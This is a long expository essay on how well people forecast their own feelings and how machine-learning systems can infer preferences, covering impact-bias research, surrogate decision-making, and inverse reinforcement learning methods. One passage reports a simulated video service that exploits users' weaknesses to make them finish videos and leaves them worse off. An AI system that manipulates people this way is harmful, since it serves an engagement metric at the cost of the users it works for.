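Focalism is a particular worry when people compare options, because they tend to concentrate on whatever differs most between them. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) of students who were about to be randomly assigned to university dormitories. The students expected the buildings, which varied a lot, to affect their happiness more than the social life, which varied less, even though they said social life mattered more when asked directly. Someone comparing two pieces of advice could make the same mistake by concentrating on a conspicuous difference that will hardly matter once she acts on either.

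### What the forecasters thought they were predicting

Some of the error may come from how psychologists ask the questions. Usually, they ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general some time after it. Later, they ask how happy those people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people who have just imagined an event take the first question to be about their feelings towards it. If so, they are answering a different question each time.

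Levine and colleagues tested this on the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, 394 students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain predicted how happy they would be if Obama won, on a scale from 1 to 9. Half predicted their happiness in general, and half their happiness about the result. The wording made almost no difference. Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 for the general question and 7.50 for the specific one, and McCain's supporters averaged 3.01 and 3.06.

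After the vote, how accurate the students' forecasts appeared depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked about their happiness in general, Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted, and McCain's were less unhappy. Both groups' forecasts were close to the feelings they reported about the result itself. Forecasts correlated at 0.89 with feelings about the result, but only at 0.30 with happiness in general.

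In a follow-up, 99 other students answered a general forecasting question about the next election, and about 75% of them said they took it to mean how they would feel when the result came to mind. In a study of 181 students awaiting an exam grade, some answered the usual general question, while others first answered two questions that separated their feelings about the grade from their overall mood. Among students who then did worse than they had hoped, those given the usual question had predicted a happiness of 4.42 and reported 6.36, while those given the extra questions had predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03. Clarifying the question this way reduced the error by about two-thirds, but students still expected to feel worse than they did.

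Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. They measured overestimation with Hedges's g, which is the difference between forecast and reported feelings divided by how much the answers vary from person to person. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They found a g of 0.80 when researchers had asked about feelings in general after a delay, but between −0.01 and 0.37 when researchers had asked about feelings toward the event itself or had asked straight after it.

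Wilson and Gilbert (2013), two of the psychologists behind the original findings, argued in *The impact bias is alive and well* that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted them, misclassified others, and averaged over conditions that were meant to produce opposite effects. Their reanalysis raised the estimated overestimation of feelings about an event from 0.37 to 0.53 after a delay, and from −0.01 to 0.50 straight after the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies selectively and without stating consistent rules, and that people were still worst at predicting their general feelings after a delay. Each of the disputed figures comes from only seven studies, so neither side's figures deserve much confidence.

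The two sides also disagreed about whether a rating still counts as an immediate reaction after two minutes spent on something else, so Levine and colleagues ran an experiment. They had 94 people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predict how bad they would feel after reading all of it. The average forecast was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the whole article. Those who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, and the difference from the forecast could be due to chance. Those who first answered questions such as how well written the article was averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

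The feeling people predicted accurately had weakened considerably within two minutes. This supports Levine and colleagues' decision to treat even short delays as delays. It also makes the accurate forecasts less useful for many decisions.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019), studied 643 students who were waiting for exam grades and 706 US citizens around the 2016 presidential election. Participants were fairly good at predicting how intensely they would feel about the event. They were worse at predicting how often they would have those feelings and how the event would affect their mood, and their overestimates of the effect on mood grew over time. Lench and colleagues also cite evidence that people underestimate how much they will enjoy talking to a stranger, so a designer can't correct forecasts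 by scaling them all down.

How much weight a forecast deserves depends on what the person will get from the option. Someone buying a concert ticket mostly cares about how she will feel during the concert and when she remembers it. Someone choosing a job will spend most of her days there thinking about other things, and she predicts her mood on those days badly.

### Satisfaction five years later

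Few experiments last long enough to test predictions about marriage or disability. Odermatt and Stutzer (2019), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, used a German survey that interviews the same people every year and asks how satisfied they are with their lives and how satisfied they expect to be in five years. They compared the forecast each person gave in the first interview after a major event with the life satisfaction that person reported five years later. The events were widowhood, unemployment, disability, marriage, and separation or divorce.

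People in the survey made systematic errors in their forecasts, at least partly because they did not foresee that they would adapt to widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage. The survey avoids two weaknesses of the earlier studies. It compares each forecast with a later report from the same person, and its question about the future doesn't ask people to imagine an event first, so they are less likely to misread it in the way Levine and colleagues describe.

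These people were also already married, widowed or disabled when they made their forecasts, so they knew what the first months were like. They still misjudged the later years, much as Kahneman and Snell's volunteers tasted the food on the first day and still misjudged how much they would like it on the eighth. But the errors may not all come from misjudging adaptation. Some may come from events that people could hardly have predicted, such as a widow meeting someone new during the five years.

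### Letting a coin decide

A forecast can be wrong without leading to a bad choice, and a person who is happier after quitting her job might have cheered up anyway. To find out whether people choose well, a researcher needs to know how they would have fared if they had chosen differently. The economist Steven Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, came closer to measuring this by persuading people to let chance influence major decisions. On his website, people who couldn't decide whether to do something such as leave a job or end a relationship could toss a virtual coin. Users tossed more than 20,000 coins, and Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later.

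Participants did not have to follow the coin toss, but those whose toss favoured a change were more likely to make one. Six months later, they were also happier than those whose toss favoured staying as they were. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.

Because chance decided who got which side, the two groups should have been alike on average before the toss. A difference in their later happiness is therefore evidence that the toss made a difference. Working out the effect of the change itself takes another step, because many people ignored the result. Suppose that 50% of those told to change did so, compared with 40% of those told to stay, and that the first group ended up 0.2 points happier on average. If the toss affected happiness only by getting more people to change, the whole 0.2 comes from the extra 10%, who must each have gained about 0.2 /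 0.1 = 2 points. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

The estimate applies only to people who were torn enough to toss a coin and who let it sway them. It doesn't show that someone who is sure she wants to stay in her job would be happier if she left. Even for the undecided, the toss might have affected happiness other than through the decision, for instance if people felt guilty about ignoring it. The comparison could also be skewed if people who regretted a change were less likely to answer the later surveys, because those who did answer would look happier than the whole group.

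Randomisation also doesn't reveal why people hesitated. Someone may have expected to be happier in a new job but stayed out of loyalty to her colleagues, in which case her forecast was right. Levitt's result is therefore better evidence about choices than about forecasts. A system that observed an undecided person staying in her job would infer that she valued staying more, but the study suggests that for many such people this inference would be a poor guide to their future happiness.

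Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* (2018) that if an experience changes people radically, those who have had it are no longer comparable with those who haven't, even if they were assigned to their groups at random. Random assignment can balance the groups beforehand, but they may judge their lives by different standards afterward.

### Asking someone who has been through it

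If people misjudge their own reactions, they could ask someone who has already had the experience. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) tested this with five-minute speed dates. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and a profile of him, while others learned only how much a woman they didn't know had enjoyed her date with him. The women who had only this report predicted more accurately. A second experiment, in which students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, had the same result. The first experiment had 25 participants and the second had 88.

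Most participants and independent judges wrongly expected information about the event to lead to better predictions than another person's reaction to it. People may therefore choose to ignore a stranger's report that could help them.

Paul's objection is that averages tell a person how an experience goes for people in general, which may not be how it will go for her. The durian example shows when this is a serious problem. Suppose again that 40% of first-time diners turn out to love durian, a value of 1, and 60% find it worthless, a value of 0. A diner who predicts 0.4 will be wrong by 0.6 if she loves it and by 0.4 if she doesn't. Squaring the errors, so that large ones count for more, and averaging them gives

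0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24

If she instead adopts the verdict of one randomly chosen diner, she will be right when they agree and wrong by 1 when they don't. They disagree with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so her average squared error is 0.48, twice what it would be if she predicted 0.4. Averaging the verdicts of a thousand diners brings her prediction back to about 0.4 and her error back to about 0.24, and asking more strangers can't reduce the error below that. To do better, she needs reports from people whose tastes resemble her own.

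Paul is right that averages have a limit, but how much that limit matters depends on how much people disagree. If everyone reacted to durian the same way, one honest report would be enough. The women in the speed-dating experiment were all students judging a short conversation with the same man, so they probably agreed more than diners do about durian or parents do about parenthood. Even when people disagree, a poor forecaster can do better by copying a stranger. A diner who confidently predicted 0.9 would have an average squared error of 0.49, slightly worse than if she had copied a randomly chosen diner.

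These calculations assume that the people who report are a fair sample, which they often aren't. Suppose 100 people try durian and 40 love it. If half of those who love it post a review, and only a fifth of the others do, they will post 20 good reviews and 12 bad ones. Someone who reads them will conclude that about 63% of people love durian. The 100 people who tried it may be unusual too, since people who expect to hate durian tend not to order it. Someone considering parenthood faces a similar problem, because most of the parents she can ask wanted children.

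People may also come to terms with an outcome partly because they can't reverse it. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study by Smith and colleagues (2009) of people after an ostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Those who could later have it reversed were less satisfied with their lives than those who couldn't. The second group's satisfaction was real, but their reports would be a poor guide for someone about to have the reversible operation.

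### Models that predict what a particular person wants

A model that knows enough about an individual can overcome the limit on averages. Film services do this by finding viewers whose past ratings resemble a person's and using those viewers' ratings to predict how she will rate a film she hasn't seen. They can then compare the prediction with the rating she gives after watching, which is close to experienced value.

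Developers of newer models have mostly tested them against choices and survey answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, generally predicted the choices of people it had no data on better than existing psychological models did. This test measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, including their mistakes, but didn't measure whether people were glad of what they chose.

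Other researchers have built "digital twins", language models built to answer questions as a particular person would. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people with their twins across 19 studies. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but twins given only a person's demographic details were just as accurate. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2. A model can get many answers roughly right by giving the answers most people give, so a designer who wants to predict individuals should also check how well it predicts the differences between them.

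When patients can't speak for themselves, for example after a severe stroke, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 studies and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed using surveys to predict a patient's preferences based on those of people with similar characteristics. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writing and past medical decisions. They argued that such a model was technically feasible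 but didn't test one on patients.

The 68% figure measures how often surrogates correctly guessed which treatments patients said they would want in hypothetical situations. A model that scored 100% on this test would reproduce the patients' forecasts, including any errors in them.

Those errors can be large. Riis and colleagues (2005), in a study described by the Happier Lives Institute, measured mood on a scale from −2 to 2. Dialysis patients averaged 0.7 and healthy people 0.8, but the healthy people predicted that their mood would average −0.4 on dialysis. If someone says in advance that she would refuse dialysis because she expects to be miserable, an accurate prediction of her choice will be that she refuses, even if she would have adapted well.

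Predicting a patient's choice may still be the right aim. Doctors ask what she would have wanted because they respect her right to decide, and she may have had reasons for refusing treatment that were unrelated to her mood. But a developer who has tested a model only against choices can't claim that following it will leave patients better off. Testing that claim would require reports from people living with the treatment, and some of the patients doctors would use the model for will never be able to give a report.

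### Which forecasts deserve weight

The evidence gives a designer some idea of when to rely on a person's own forecast.

| What the person predicts | How well people do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an event will feel good or bad | Very well | Review by the Happier Lives Institute |
| How strongly she will feel about an event when she thinks about it | Fairly well, though psychologists dispute how well | Levine and colleagues; Lench and colleagues; disputed by Wilson and Gilbert |
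| Her general mood some time after an event | Badly, usually expecting too large an effect | Gilbert and colleagues; Lench and colleagues |
| Her satisfaction with life years after a major event | Badly, partly because she overlooks adaptation | Odermatt and Stutzer |
| How her taste for something will change with repetition | Very badly | Kahneman and Snell |
| What she will want when she is more or less hungry | With a bias towards what she wants now | *Predicting Hunger* |

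None of these studies followed people into first-time parenthood, so a designer has to reason from the most similar cases. People are fairly good at predicting how they will feel about something specific, as a woman does when she expects to love her child. If she also expects to be happier in general five years later, that prediction deserves much less weight, and reports from parents who resemble her may be a better guide.

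## Separating what people expect from what they want

Someone who overestimates how much she will enjoy a bigger house may buy one, and an observer who sees only the purchase will overestimate it too. To avoid this, a designer can estimate what she believed when she chose together with what she values. This works best when the mistaken belief is about the world, such as whether a shop is open. When she is unsure of her own tastes, more choices of the same kind can't fully separate what she expects to enjoy from what she would enjoy.

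### A closed noodle shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, was an early attempt in machine learning to separate what people expect from what they want. Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. They follow the Boltzmann choice model, but they act on the value they expect from each move, given the probability they assign to each state of the world. For example, someone might be 90% sure that the Noodle Shop is open, then update that probability by Bayes' rule when she finds the door locked.

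The model also represents temptation, with hyperbolic discounting. A reward that is d days away is worth 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value now, where a higher k means a more impatient person. At k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her now, so she will change her mind as the date approaches. Some of the simulated people foresee such reversals and take a longer route to avoid passing the Donut Store. Others set off for the Vegetarian Cafe, pass the Donut Store on the way and give in.

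An observer who sees only a person's route has to infer her values, beliefs, impatience and tendency to make random errors. Suppose she takes a long route to the Vegetarian Cafe, passing the Noodle Shop, which is closed that day. An observer who assumes she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted vegetarian food and took an odd route to get it. But she may have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe when she found the shop closed.

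Some invented numbers show how modelling her beliefs changes the conclusion. The observer starts with even odds that she prefers noodles and, independently, even odds that she thinks the shop is open. Someone who prefers noodles and thinks the shop is open takes this route 90% of the time, and anyone else takes it 10% of the time. After seeing the route, the observer's probability that she prefers noodles is

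(0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.3, or about 83%.

If an observer were certain that she knew the shop was closed, the observer's estimate would stay at 50%, because she would be equally unlikely to take that route whether or not she liked noodles.

The difference matters when circumstances change. If the Noodle Shop reopens, a system that has only learned to predict her route will expect her at the cafe again. Economists separate preferences from behaviour for the same reason. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data can't show what a lower tax would do. Economists there estimated what car buyers wanted, then used a model to predict what they would buy at other tax rates.

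Evans and colleagues tested their model by asking people to explain the same routes. A group of 120 people, who knew that the walker had accurate information, gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people, who didn't know this, wrote their own explanations, and the three most plausible kinds were the same for them as for the model. In a final experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the Donut Store twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once. About 54% concluded that she preferred the cafe, and the model gave this a probability of 59%. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts.

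The 54% has a margin of error of seven points, so people may have been evenly split. The agreement also shows only that the model's inferences resemble people's. The walkers were invented, so they had no real preferences to check either answer against, and Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human judgement.

### When uncertainty helps

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, showed that uncertainty can make a person's values easier to infer, even though the observer then has to work out the person's beliefs too. Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests were always conclusive, every doctor would treat exactly the patients who were having one, and an observer would learn nothing about how bad each doctor thinks it is to miss a heart attack compared with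 treating someone who isn't having one.

When the evidence is unclear, a doctor has to weigh these mistakes against each other. Laidlaw and Russell scale their costs to add up to 1, so that an unnecessary treatment costs c and a missed heart attack costs 1 − c. If the chance of a heart attack is q, treating the patient has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c, and not treating him has an expected cost of q × (1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

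(1 − q) × c ≤ q × (1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c.

The doctor's treatment threshold therefore equals c. If she treats a patient with a 20% chance of a heart attack but not one with a 10% chance, c is between 0.1 and 0.2, so she considers a missed heart attack four to nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

The number of decisions an observer needs depends on how many patients fall near the threshold. An observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from ln(2/δ) / (pε) decisions, where p is roughly the density of patients around the threshold. If patients' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 with 95% probability. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. If every case is clear-cut, so that no patients fall near the threshold, no number of decisions is enough.

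The observer can sometimes estimate c even when a doctor decides badly. For example, a doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which evidence she ignores, he needs no more decisions than before. If he doesn't know, he can still estimate c if an extra technical condition holds, but halving the margin of error may take about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

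Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor makes separate yes-or-no decisions and minimises expected cost. They also assume that she and the observer both know the true probabilities, which is a serious restriction when the aim is to separate beliefs from values. Suppose that a doctor with a c of 0.2 believes every patient's risk is twice what it really is. She will treat anyone whose true risk is at least 10%, so an observer who uses the true risks will infer a c of 0.1. He will conclude that she thinks a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she thinks it is four times as bad. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers a related problem, in which a system calculates beliefs from an inaccurate model of the world. Errors in those beliefs add a term to the error in the learned rewards, beyond the usual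 error from limited data.

### Choosing between unfinished sequences

In their RLHF experiment, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters judged each clip by the total reward within it. But raters may also think about what will happen next. Someone comparing two short stretches of a chess game will probably prefer the one that leaves her side in a stronger position, although nobody wins in either.

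*Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, by Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy, illustrates this with a robot that has to reach treasure on a grid, where every step has a small cost. One clip shows the robot moving left at a cost of 1, and another shows it taking a different path at a cost of 2. If only the costs within the clips mattered, everyone would prefer the move to the left. But a person who thinks there is a dead end on the left will prefer the other clip, while someone who thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, closer to the treasure, will prefer the move to the left.

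Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip as

the rewards within the clip + V(the final position),

where V is the further reward that the person expects from that position onwards. They put these scores into the Boltzmann formula and estimate the rewards and V together. V may be wrong, because it only represents what the person believes. An earlier model by Knox and colleagues scored each action by how far it fell short of the best available one. That also lets beliefs affect choices, but it recovers the person's goals only if her beliefs are correct. A system that used it, and knew that the robot couldn't leave the grid, would conclude from her choice that she wanted the robot to go left for its own sake.

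The new method can separate goals from beliefs because V depends only on where a clip ends, while the rewards depend on everything in it. If two clips end in the same position, V cancels out, so any preference between them must come from the rewards. A chess fan may prefer clips in which her side captures the queen. With enough comparisons, the system can learn that she values the capture only because she expects it to lead to a win.

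Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method works, given enough data, under two main assumptions. The first is that a reward function can capture what the person wants from complete futures. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. The futures she imagines can be quite unrealistic. They tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One of them wrongly believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer when both clips ended in the same place.

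The experiment used a lot of comparisons for 25 squares. Its simulated people also chose exactly as the model assumes, so it doesn't show that real raters do. The method also requires people to be able to judge, at least to some extent, whether a clip shows what they want. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models the beliefs of evaluators who have to judge from what they observe, and defines how much ambiguity remains even when the probability of every choice is known.

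### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Each of these methods assumes something about how people get from their beliefs and values to a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that designers can't avoid making such an assumption. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

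Someone who always orders mango may love it and choose well, hate it and always choose what she likes least, or have no preferences about food and order it out of habit. These explanations fit her orders equally well, and would still do so if the observer knew what she would order from every possible menu. Ng and Russell found a less severe problem, in which many reward functions fit the behaviour of someone who chooses optimally. An observer can largely resolve that ambiguity by watching the person in enough different situations.

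Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices doesn't help identify her values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both her values and her way of choosing takes very little extra code, so the explanation in which she hates mango is about as simple as the one in which she loves it. An explanation without any values is simpler still, because it needs only a description of what she does. They conjecture that a realistic explanation is more complex, because it has to specify her biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this conjecture with informal arguments. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, and there is no settled definition of "reasonable".

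Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect as perverse reasoning. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing with great confidence. Alice calls, which is consistent with two different motives. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the unlikely pair.

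Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in real life an observer could learn more by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but add that people who interpret one another this way already assume a great deal. Examining the process that produced her decision might also help, if the observer could tell which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

The same difficulty arises with ordinary comparison data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in value between the options, multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default tendency to choose one of them. If 73% of diners choose mango over durian, the log-odds are about 1. With an attention of 5, mango could be worth 0.2 more than durian with no default (5 × 0.2 = 1), or 0.2 less with a default of 2 in its favour (5 × (−0.2) + 2 = 1). Neither more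 choices of this kind nor a larger reward model can settle which is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a designer has to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasoning well. People make such assumptions about one another all the time. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of someone red in the face and shouting insults. Most people would assume that he is angry and that this isn't a good thing. Similarly, a designer who assumes that people usually order food they expect to like can rule out the possibility that a diner who always orders mango hates it.

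These assumptions can be good enough for practical use. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Its designers assumed that people mostly choose sensible routes. That may be correct, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the designers couldn't have derived it from the trips alone.

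Learning more about people's mistakes also carries a risk. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video service designed only to get users to finish each video. When the service had information about both what users liked and which tricks worked on them, they finished about 77% of the videos, compared with 46% under a different system that always chose the video they would prefer. Yet the first service left users worse off than if they had watched nothing, while the second left them better off. The size of the effect means little because Gorman and Armstrong chose how much enjoyment and wasted time counted, but the simulation shows why a designer should care how a system will use a model of people's weaknesses.

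### Uncertainty about one's own taste

The methods above account for people's uncertainty about the world but not about what they value. This gap remains even if a designer can safely assume that diners have coherent beliefs and, apart from random errors, choose according to expected value.

| Work | What the chooser may not know | What the chooser has to know |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* | Whether a shop is open | How much she likes each place to eat |
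| Laidlaw and Russell | Whether a patient is having a heart attack | How bad each mistake is, and the true odds |
| *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* | What will happen after a clip ends | How much she values what the clip shows |

A designer could treat a diner's taste as one more unknown fact about the world, as Pettigrew recommends people do with their own tastes. For a single choice, the mathematics is then the same as for the noodle shop. If the diner can learn from experience, the model also has to track how her beliefs about the rewards change, as Rawat and Rust point out.

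The system can correct for a person's mistaken belief only when someone can check the truth. Anyone can check whether the Noodle Shop is open. Once the system has worked out that a walker wants noodles and wrongly thinks the shop is open, it can replace her belief with the truth and predict what she would do if she knew. It can't do this for a diner who has never eaten durian, because nobody has yet observed whether she would love it. It can only make a better guess from other evidence, such as reports from people with similar tastes.

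Often the system can't even tell that she is guessing. Consider again the two diners for whom durian has an expected value of 0.4. The regular has eaten it since childhood and knows that it is worth exactly that to him, while the newcomer gives it a 40% chance of being worth 1 to her and otherwise 0. If each of them has to choose between durian and a fruit they know well, the Boltzmann model with β = 5 gives these probabilities:

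| Worth of the other fruit | Regular chooses durian | Newcomer chooses durian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 27% |

The two columns match for any other fruit and any value of β, because durian enters the formula only through its expected value. Gambles don't distinguish the diners either. For example, a coin toss between durian and a fruit worth 0.6 has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 for both.

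Every order is as likely from a regular as from a newcomer, so an observer who uses Bayes' rule learns nothing about which kind of diner he is watching. If he starts at 50–50, he will still be at 50–50 after a million choices, as long as none of them follows a first taste of durian.

The designer could assume that people dislike uncertainty itself, in which case the newcomer would order durian less often than the regular. But then, when someone avoided durian, the observer couldn't tell whether she disliked the uncertainty or expected to like durian less.

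Bets on the unknown facts can reveal more. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a paper on the theory of choice, gives a procedure for working out a person's values from choices between options whose results don't depend on the unknown facts, and then her beliefs from choices between bets and sure things. For the diners, a bet might be a ticket worth 1 to its holder if he or she turns out to love durian, and nothing otherwise. The regular would value the ticket at 0 and the newcomer at 0.4, so their choices would now differ.

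A bet on whether the noodle shop is open would be easy to arrange, since anyone can check. A bet on taste pays out only after the diner has eaten durian and somebody has established whether she loves it, usually by asking her, and the bet gives her a reason to say yes. Choices between sets of options, such as a menu that allows a taste before ordering and one that doesn't, can also distinguish the two diners. A designer who has only their orders needs other information, and the simplest is whether each diner has eaten durian before.

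## Learning from people who are still finding out what they like

The newcomer to durian and the regular can order the same way until the newcomer first tastes it, but then their orders diverge. Suppose, as before, that mango is worth 0.6 to both of them and durian 0.4 to the regular, while the newcomer has a 0.4 chance of loving durian. With β = 5, the regular still chooses durian 27% of the time. The newcomer now chooses it 88% of the time if she loved it and about 5% of the time if she didn't. The chance that she orders it three more times in a row is 0.4 × 0.88³, or about 27%, compared with about 2% for the regular. An observer who thought the two equally likely before seeing three such orders would then be 93% sure he was watching the newcomer.

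People tend to repeat what pleased them and drop what didn't, so a sequence of choices can carry information that a single choice lacks. To use that information, an observer needs some model of how people learn.

### Apples, bananas and a change of button

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that a person's policy stays fixed during observation. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, replaced this assumption with a model of someone who is still learning. Their example is a listener who doesn't know how much she enjoys a genre of music until she tries it.

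The simplest case has two actions, like two buttons on an unreliable vending machine. Button A usually delivers an apple and button B usually delivers a banana, but with probability ε the machine delivers the other fruit. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers. An expert knows how the machine works, so she reveals her preference by favouring one button. A learner starts with no idea what either button is worth, so the observer learns nothing from her first press but can learn from her second, because she tends to press the same button again if she liked the fruit and to switch if she didn't.

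An example with invented numbers shows when each of them is more informative. A fruit she likes is worth 1, a fruit she dislikes is worth −1, and β = 1. The learner values a button at what its fruit was worth to her. The observer starts with even odds.

| Chance of the wrong fruit (ε) | Probability that an expert who presses A twice likes apples | Probability that a learner who gets an apple and presses the same button again likes apples |
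|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 69% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 73% |

When ε is 0.5, the choice of button doesn't affect which fruit comes out, so an expert has no reason to prefer either button. The learner still reacts to whichever fruit she gets. In their own calculation, Giles and Chan also found that more noise made the expert less informative but didn't change how informative the learner was.

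The learner's advantage here depends on her mistaking luck for evidence about the button. If she realised the machine was random, she would stop reacting, and an observer who expected her to react would draw the wrong conclusion. A person's changes in behaviour are informative only to an observer who knows roughly how she learns.

### A simulated learner for every hypothesis

Giles and Chan built this into the usual Bayesian method as follows.

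1. The system creates a simulated learner for each candidate reward function. All of them start with the same beliefs.
2. When the person acts, the system calculates how likely each simulated learner was to act in the same way, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate.
3. The system works out how rewarding the result would have been under each candidate, and each simulated learner updates its beliefs accordingly.
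4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 with the person's next action.

The system never observes how much the person enjoyed anything. It needs data on what happened to her, such as which fruit she got, and it calculates how much she would have enjoyed that under each hypothesis about her tastes. After a first durian, for example, the simulated diner who loves it becomes likely to order it again, and the one who hates it becomes unlikely to. The real diner's next order is then evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

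Giles and Chan tested the method on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function or learning rule. In one test, they chose four reward functions under which a Boltzmann chooser that had finished learning would behave identically, so watching an expert could not tell them apart. The system identified the right one with near certainty by watching a learner with β = 5 over 500 runs, because a learner makes different mistakes under each reward function before settling into the same behaviour.

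Another test used a grid of 25 squares with a hole and two reward squares. Each reward square could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gave 25 hypotheses that were equally likely at the start. The simulated person sometimes slipped sideways from the direction she chose. At β = 2, the system could learn more about the rewards from a learner than from an expert with the same β, but at β = 10 it learned more from the expert.

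The system did badly when it assumed that a learner's policy was fixed. After 181 runs, it gave the true reward function a probability of just over 4%, so it had learned almost nothing. It did about as badly when it treated an expert as a learner. The misleading evidence came mostly from the early runs, and Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice of letting people practise before researchers start collecting data. That works when people are controlling a simulated robot, but it is harder to arrange when someone's first attempts at choosing music are the data.

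The system still worked when its assumptions about how the person learned were somewhat wrong. One setting of the learning rule controlled how much she relied on the rewards she later collected rather than on her existing estimates of what would follow. When the true value of this setting was 0.5, the system gave the correct reward function a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. The assumed value had to be very far from the true one before the system did about as poorly as one that ignored her learning altogether.

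These results show that modelling learning can matter a great deal, but the simulated people followed rules that Giles and Chan wrote. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies here, since a designer can't tell from behaviour alone which learning rule a person follows. Related methods make stronger assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes that the observer can see the learner's successive policy parameters, which isn't possible with people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) estimates the policies from behaviour instead, but assumes that the learner improves by stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network.

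### Two models of a learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can guarantee without knowing a person's learning rule, assuming only that the person eventually learns. After each choice, the person finds out how rewarding it was. The observer sees the choice but not the reward, and has to estimate the person's reward function at every step.

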